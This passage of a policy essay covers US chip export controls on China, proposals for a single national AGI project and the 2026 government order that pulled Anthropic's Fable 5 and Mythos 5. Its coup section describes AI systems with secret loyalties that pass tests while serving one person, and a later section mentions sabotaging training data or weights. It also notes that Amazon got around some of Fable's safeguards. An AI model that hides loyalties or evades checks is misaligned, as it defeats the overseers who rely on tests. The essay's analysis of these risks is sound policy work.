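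Sales then jumped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $27,000, that would equal nearly 90,000 H200s. Nvidia announced the figure on November 17 and said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume. It also left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

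The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. According to the concentration argument, such pressure is to be expected when officials decide case by case.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate is rough, but even the middle figure would be large compared with Huawei's output.

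The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the case, drawing largely on New York Times reporting. Three weeks after the October 2023 revision, a new Singaporean company took over Megaspeed, and four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running a data centre, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then got a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought AI chips worth billions. Sellers needed no licence, because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it.

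Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He had resigned in November, but the board had reinstated him. He told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the export rules. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. The Justice Department is also investigating.

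Huang did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which matters more than the admission. Senators asked him repeatedly, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. McGuire wants investigators to trace the chips to individual data centres, which seems right, since without a count nobody can say how much the controls have denied China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also blamed the government, asking why it let Huang sell to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

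Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this on November 16, 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

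"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, or about 760 H200s at 15,824 TPP each. That is small by current standards but not trivial, and a Chinese company could apparently still rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites. Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files the required reports. All five countries were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, so the new rule brings back some of the old controls on third countries, without the quotas.

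John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own.

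At the start of December 2026, a seller can still apply to export H200s to China, but Nvidia is not shipping any. Renting large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies requires a licence, which officials grant or refuse case by case. McGuire describes the rule as a prohibition, but that is accurate only if officials refuse the applications. He also expects Congress to pass three bills by the end of the year. One of them would write restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that a president could not trade them away.

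### How much computing power the controls have denied

The advantage argument holds only if the controls leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. China does have less than the United States. Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China had about 15 percent. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons to hide their machines.

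Some of this difference would exist anyway, because American companies spend so much. ABC News cites an estimate that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. But Chinese companies also have money, and some have said they could not spend it as they wished. Tencent told investors in late 2025 that its capital spending would be lower than planned because it could not get enough AI chips.

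Other Chinese developers have said much the same. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve existing customers. These developers have some reason to blame the chips, since blaming their researchers would be more embarrassing. But they are describing their own companies, and their investors and Chinese officials would rather hear that China is catching up.

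### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which was built on V3 and trained to reason step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well on many tests as the best reasoning model OpenAI had then made public. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, largely because investors had read that V3 cost less than $6 million to train.

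The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3 and covers one successful training run. The run used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek owned. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

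Many people took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed. A company without access to the best chips had nearly matched the American leaders, and the shortage may have helped by forcing it to be efficient. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each piece of text, and it does much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication, and limited how many groups of chips each piece of text could be sent to. This let them work around the H800's slow connections, which were supposed to make the chip acceptable for export. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights.

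Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that the cost of training a model of given ability was already falling several-fold each year, so a cheaper model in late 2024 was roughly in line with the trend. Efficient methods also don't replace chips, because a company that learns to do more with each chip wants more of them. American developers could copy what DeepSeek had published and run it on far larger clusters. On this view, DeepSeek did brilliant work under real limits on its chip supply. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits if its rivals are short of chips, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

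The main question is whether more computing power still makes models more capable once everyone knows the efficient methods. DeepSeek seems to think it does. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power, and that the company planned to use more.

The timing also weakens the claim that the controls failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success therefore shows that the 2022 thresholds were badly drawn, but is weak evidence about the stricter rules that replaced them. Chips take time to install and models take time to train, so a control's effects usually appear a year or two after it starts. The November 2026 rule would at least have complicated a similar project on rented chips. V3's cluster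 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the new limit. A company that stayed just below the limit would need about five months for the same training, instead of two.

### The cost to American suppliers

The advantage argument also requires that export controls harm the United States less than China. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva tracked American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected around the announcements, an average loss of $857 million in market value and a total loss of about $130 billion. The suppliers later had lower profits, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks. They also tended to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the economists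 found no sign that the suppliers made up for the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

These are real costs, but the study provides little evidence about AI chips in particular. It covers many industries and mostly concerns controls on named Chinese companies, not the 2022 thresholds. AI chips are also unusual in being scarce. If Nvidia cannot sell an H200 in Shanghai, it can probably sell it in Texas, so each refused licence costs Nvidia much less than it would cost a company with unsold stock. Nvidia's shares rose more than thirteenfold between November 2022 and October 2026, and the controls were in force for almost all of that period.

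Huang objects to the limits' longer-term effects. Technopolis News quotes him as saying in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". If Chinese developers write their software for Huawei's chips, Huawei gets the revenue and experience to improve them and may eventually sell them to the rest of the world.

### Whether the controls spurred Chinese chipmaking

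A commenter on BIS's 2022 rule predicted that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American chips. James writes that this has now happened and that domestic chips dominate the Chinese market. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), by three researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls pushed China to build its own supply chain and deprived American companies of revenue that they would have spent on research. The New York Fed economists also thought that China had responded by innovating more at home and buying more from suppliers outside the United States.

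It is hard to know how much of this the controls caused. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency official policy in 2015, long before the AI chip rules. But private Chinese companies had mostly preferred to buy better foreign products. The controls gave them a strong reason to try domestic suppliers, and the reversals of 2025 gave them another, because companies don't want to plan data centres around chips that the US may ban again. The Chinese government's reluctance to allow imports of licensed H20s and H200s suggests that it now values independence enough to accept a shortage.

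Chinese chip production also remains small. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's production that year would amount to about 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power, and that the share would fall to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire supports the controls, and the 2027 forecast is uncertain, but the main constraints on Chinese production are well known. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and since December 2024 it has been unable to legally import the fastest memory. Huawei's existing output also relies partly on foreign parts. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million chip parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of the controls.

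The controls could have sped up China's chip industry and still left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would have had. The advantage argument depends on whether the extra domestic chips make up for the American chips China couldn't buy. So far they probably don't. If Huawei made 200,000 of its best chips in 2025, their combined TPP would equal that of about 160,000 H200s, and Nvidia seems to have sold China more than half that number in a single quarter of 2026, when both governments were limiting the trade. This could change in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers solve the printing problem. The controls would then have given the United States several years of advantage but left it with a stronger competitor.

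## Proposals for a single national AI project

Chip controls leave private companies to decide what to train. Some writers and officials want the US government to go much further and combine the leading American developers into one project under its direction. Their usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A single project would centralise control of AI more completely than any other proposal, so the concentration argument applies to it most strongly. Its supporters rely mainly on the advantage argument and also think one project would be safer than several.

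The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do any mental work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it.

### The case for one project

The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a book-length series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading companies might agree to merge under pressure, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, rather than be nationalised. The government would deal with the joint venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would help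 pay for an enormous cluster of chips.

Security is the most important part of his argument. He thinks no private company can protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. A theft would end the American lead and make American safety work pointless, since the thief would decide how carefully to use the model. He thinks proper protection requires extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring and guarded buildings of the kind intelligence agencies use. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same case and asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab already. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

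A single project could also pool the compute that rival companies now hold separately. If four companies with equal numbers of chips merged, they could train a model with four times the compute that any of them had alone. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. On that trend, the merger would bring a given training run forward by about a year. This gain is substantial but happens only once, and some of the chips would have to stop serving customers.

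Aschenbrenner wants the extra speed partly so that the project can slow down later. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country only two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, when AI systems are automating AI research and improving very quickly. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months or devote much of its compute to safety research, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on Chinese AI. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly restarting work.

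The US does not currently have a two-year lead over China. Pooling compute would add a year to the estimated gap of four to seven months, making the lead about a year and a half, and only if China did not speed up in response. Aschenbrenner also expected open-weight models to fall a couple of years behind. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, called this Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake, but rated three of his eight main predictions as on track. Early critics such as Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, focused on his forecast of AGI by 2027. After two more years of rapid progress, the size of the lead looks like a bigger problem for his plan than the date.

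The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, endorsed the idea in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* reported that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy. The commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for the project's supplies. That sounds more like a subsidy for several competing companies than a merger.

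The Manhattan Project is an outdated comparison if the aim is only to spend more. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. Five large technology companies invested about four times that in 2025. The government's special contribution would be secrecy, legal powers and the ability to make rivals work together.

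### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but in practice it is a programme to speed up science with AI. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and a set of AI tools in one secure platform. Researchers will use the platform on at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. Officials have 270 days from the order to try to show the platform working on at least one of these problems.

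The Genesis Mission centralises the government's own computers and data. It does not merge AI companies, take over their model weights or require anyone to get permission to train a model. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but these companies still compete. A later government could use its computing platform to start a single project, though it would still need the companies' researchers and most of their chips.

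### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how competition affects safety. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. If *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if *μ* is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

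The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Payoffs depend on who wins and on whether the AI works:

- A team gets 1 if its own AI works.
- Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

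Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. But the team also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

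*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*).

Teams choose different safety levels if they know more. When each of *n* teams knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The weakest teams therefore take the greatest risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on the lead *Δ* of the best team over the second best, and the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to catch up, for an expected payoff of 0.2. It has no reason to try, because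 letting the leader win gives it the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). A team that is further ahead can thus choose more safety without being overtaken, which is Aschenbrenner's point about using a lead to improve safety.

Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are racing, with *μ* = 1, and the American companies merge. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from the formulas.

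| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The merger greatly reduces the chance of disaster if enmity stays the same, but a race between two national projects would probably be more bitter than one among companies. If the merger raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster falls only from 60 to 50 percent when nobody knows any capability, and hardly at all when everyone knows every capability.

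These numbers come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it cannot represent four companies that are on decent terms with each other and hostile to a fifth. It also leaves out pooled compute, since a merged team draws its capability from the same range as before, and this makes the merger look worse than it should. However, the model also assumes that any team can choose complete safety, so a team with no rivals would face no risk. This makes the merger look better than it should, because a real project could take every precaution it knew of and still build something dangerous.

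In the model, adding competitors can reduce the risk. With *μ* = 4, *e* = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, two teams produce a 4.7 percent chance of disaster and five teams produce 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others. Still, Armstrong and colleagues found that merging teams usually lowers the risk, as does building trust between them. A national project merges teams but may well damage trust.

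### Would one project slow the race?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considered many of the effects that the model omits. It concluded that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but it could not tell whether the race with China would become better or worse. Pooled compute might give the United States a lead that it could later use to improve safety. But China might respond by centralising its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project.

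A bigger lead might also be hard to use for a pause. If a government justifies a project to the public as the way to beat China, its leaders will find it awkward to announce that they are stopping for six months. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security is itself dangerous. It also argues that Aschenbrenner gave too little thought to a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation.

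Competition among companies also has some safety benefits, because rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. Forethought thinks regulation could prevent much of the corner-cutting without a merger, but Aschenbrenner argues that regulators would be too slow if the situation changed every week and someone had to decide immediately whether to delay a training run. He admits he is not confident that a government project would make those decisions well either.

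On security, Forethought agrees that one project would be harder to steal from than several. But thieves would also try harder, and a very large project could have as many staff and buildings to guard as the companies it replaced. The government could instead protect several companies or require them to meet strict standards. The security argument is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case, but it mainly supports government help with security. To justify a merger, he would need to show that agencies could protect one developer but not three or four. Forethought, whose researchers say they are not security experts, sees no reason in principle why agencies could not protect that many.

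Aschenbrenner also thinks some form of government project is inevitable and the only choice is whether to start early. Forethought disagrees, arguing that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but a second one can survive as long as the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. It adds that a government worried about national security can hire several contractors, as it does for aircraft.

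### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, although its researchers stress that they are very uncertain. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain the danger in more detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that a leader cannot seize or hold a country without soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, so a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle.

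They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only those leaders, for instance by building a force of military robots that carries out any order from the head of state, legal or not. Developers could also give AI systems secret loyalties. A model might behave normally in every test while serving one person's interests, and if the armed forces adopted it, that person could use the military's weapons against the government. Because AI increasingly helps to build new AI, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack opponents or design new weapons.

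A single project would make all of these easier. It would have no competitors with the skill and motive to discover a secret loyalty, or selling similar models that forced it to release its own. It would also work closely with the president and the armed forces, who already have more power than any company.

Aschenbrenner replies that private control is worse. If a company built superintelligence, its chief executive might be able to overthrow the government, and he thinks internal controls at AI companies are so poor that even an ordinary employee could go rogue unnoticed. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. He writes that special arrangements for governing AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive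 in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. He suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials, to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about.

This is a good argument against leaving the companies alone, but a weaker one for merging them, because generals can refuse illegal orders only while armies consist of people. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator's robot army would be perfectly obedient and would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. An American robot army would be just as obedient unless its designers made it refuse unlawful orders. Several companies, even badly run ones, could at least detect each other's abuses, as long as none of them pulled far ahead.

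Both sides have suggested safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check the systems for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the same capabilities, so that no single office has a monopoly. Forethought suggests limiting a national project to basic training and safety tests, and letting private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. If a private company took the lead instead, the government could make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best model. Forethought objects to relying on such rules for a national project because the people in charge could abandon them once they had enough power, which would be easier than abolishing a competitor.

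### Calls for public ownership in 2026

Public ownership became an active political issue in June 2026, when Trump said the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Anthropic stayed out.

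Adam Thierer opposed the idea in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major communications technology has produced similar calls for central control. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Republicans of hypocrisy for welcoming state ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists.

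Government shares in AI companies would not by themselves create a single project, because the companies would still compete, keep their own weights and train on their own chips. But the government would profit from companies whose models it reviews before release, which would give it a reason to approve those models and to be stricter with competitors in which it owns no shares. Supporters of a public fund can fairly say that it would give citizens some of the profits from AI, but it would not improve security or safety.

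Full nationalisation would give the government actual control. In October, the journalist Ackerman called for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction. He worries about people's jobs, freedom and lives, which would be at stake even if China had no AI industry. But nationalisation would give the same weapon to whoever runs the executive branch, so on its own it addresses the concern about concentrated power only for people who trust that branch more than the companies. A government could also own several developers and keep them separate, which would preserve some of the checks that a merger removes.

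### How a rival might respond

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think China would sabotage an American project rather than wait for it to succeed. They imagine the US government using emergency production powers to send chips to a compound in the desert. The compound would be easy to see by satellite, and many of the best researchers for the project would be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to act because the United States could dominate it if the project built superintelligence and kept control of it, and everyone would be in danger if the project lost control.

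They describe a series of escalating attacks. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or insiders could then secretly damage the training data or the weights, so that the finished model performed badly and nobody knew why. If that failed, China could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power systems with cyber weapons, then bomb the building, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Putting the data centre underground would not stop hackers or insiders, and it would take three to five times as long as building it normally and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

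Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. They believe this standoff already exists, since either country could sabotage the other's most threatening project. Their evidence is mostly by analogy to cases such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme but did not end it, and a country racing to superintelligence might accept a few months' delay.

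China would have the same reasons to attack a private company that was about to build superintelligence as to attack a government project, so the objection applies to any attempt at dominance. But a single project would be a clearer target than several companies and a more obvious sign of hostile intent. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" and treats them as another reason for the government to guard the data centres.

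The main advantage that supporters claim for a national project, better protection against theft and sabotage, might make the standoff between the US and China more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. If a national project achieved this level of protection, China might have to choose between bombing an American data centre and accepting American dominance.

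Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. The two governments could make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections. An AI system could inspect the sites and report only whether they were following the rules, without revealing their secrets. These measures need a fair amount of cooperation between Washington and Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to cooperate, whereas Aschenbrenner expects China to accept limits only after it has clearly lost.

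Some researchers have considered a joint international project instead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which the group regards as work in progress, examines how governments might develop AGI together. Aschenbrenner favours a narrower coalition of democracies, modelled on the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Allies with a veto would be a real check on an American president, but China would have as much reason as before to attack the project. Including China would remove much of that reason and, in the race model, reduce the number of teams and their enmity. It would also leave the world with one dominant AI project, whose members would have to trust each other not to take it over.

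## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, though it has not merged or taken over any AI developers. By then, Anthropic had spent two months deciding for itself who could use an earlier version.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

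Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million of free use. The partners were supposed to repair their software before attackers got comparable models. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and checking and repairing them had become the slow part. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

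Glasswing fits the safety reason for restrictions because it applied to Americans as well as foreigners, and Anthropic meant to widen access as safeguards improved. But it let one company choose who got a powerful hacking tool, and officials came to distrust its choices. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

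Anthropic cut the company off. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had threatened export controls over the case, but a source close to Anthropic said no threat was necessary. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Anthropic released its next model.

### The release and the shutdown

Anthropic released that model on Tuesday, June 9, in two versions. Mythos 5 went to selected Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same model with stronger safeguards, including automatic filters that passed many questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone. To address this, it set Fable's filters so strictly that they also blocked many harmless requests.

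Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the government accepted this plan. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected. Anthropic has also said it had explicit approval. An administration official replied that the company knew someone might get past the safeguards and released the model anyway.

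Within two days, Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to harm the company.

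Officials say they spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, effective immediately, to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

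Anthropic already kept its best models from users in hostile countries, but a user's location does not reveal their citizenship. Asking every customer for a passport would not have been enough, because many companies build the models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that such a company might have to check which of its employees and contractors could access the model, even indirectly. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic could not risk guessing who was a foreign citizen. Its older models stayed available.

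That afternoon, officials had asked for this shutdown. Export law gives Commerce no general power to withdraw an American product from American customers, but a ban on foreign users had the same effect because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. That probably explains why officials responded to a weakness in the safeguards by restricting access by nationality.

### The reopening

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Talks broke off on Tuesday without a deal, then resumed. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction.

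On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the government reopened the version with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if it trusted a list of known users more than it trusted the filters.

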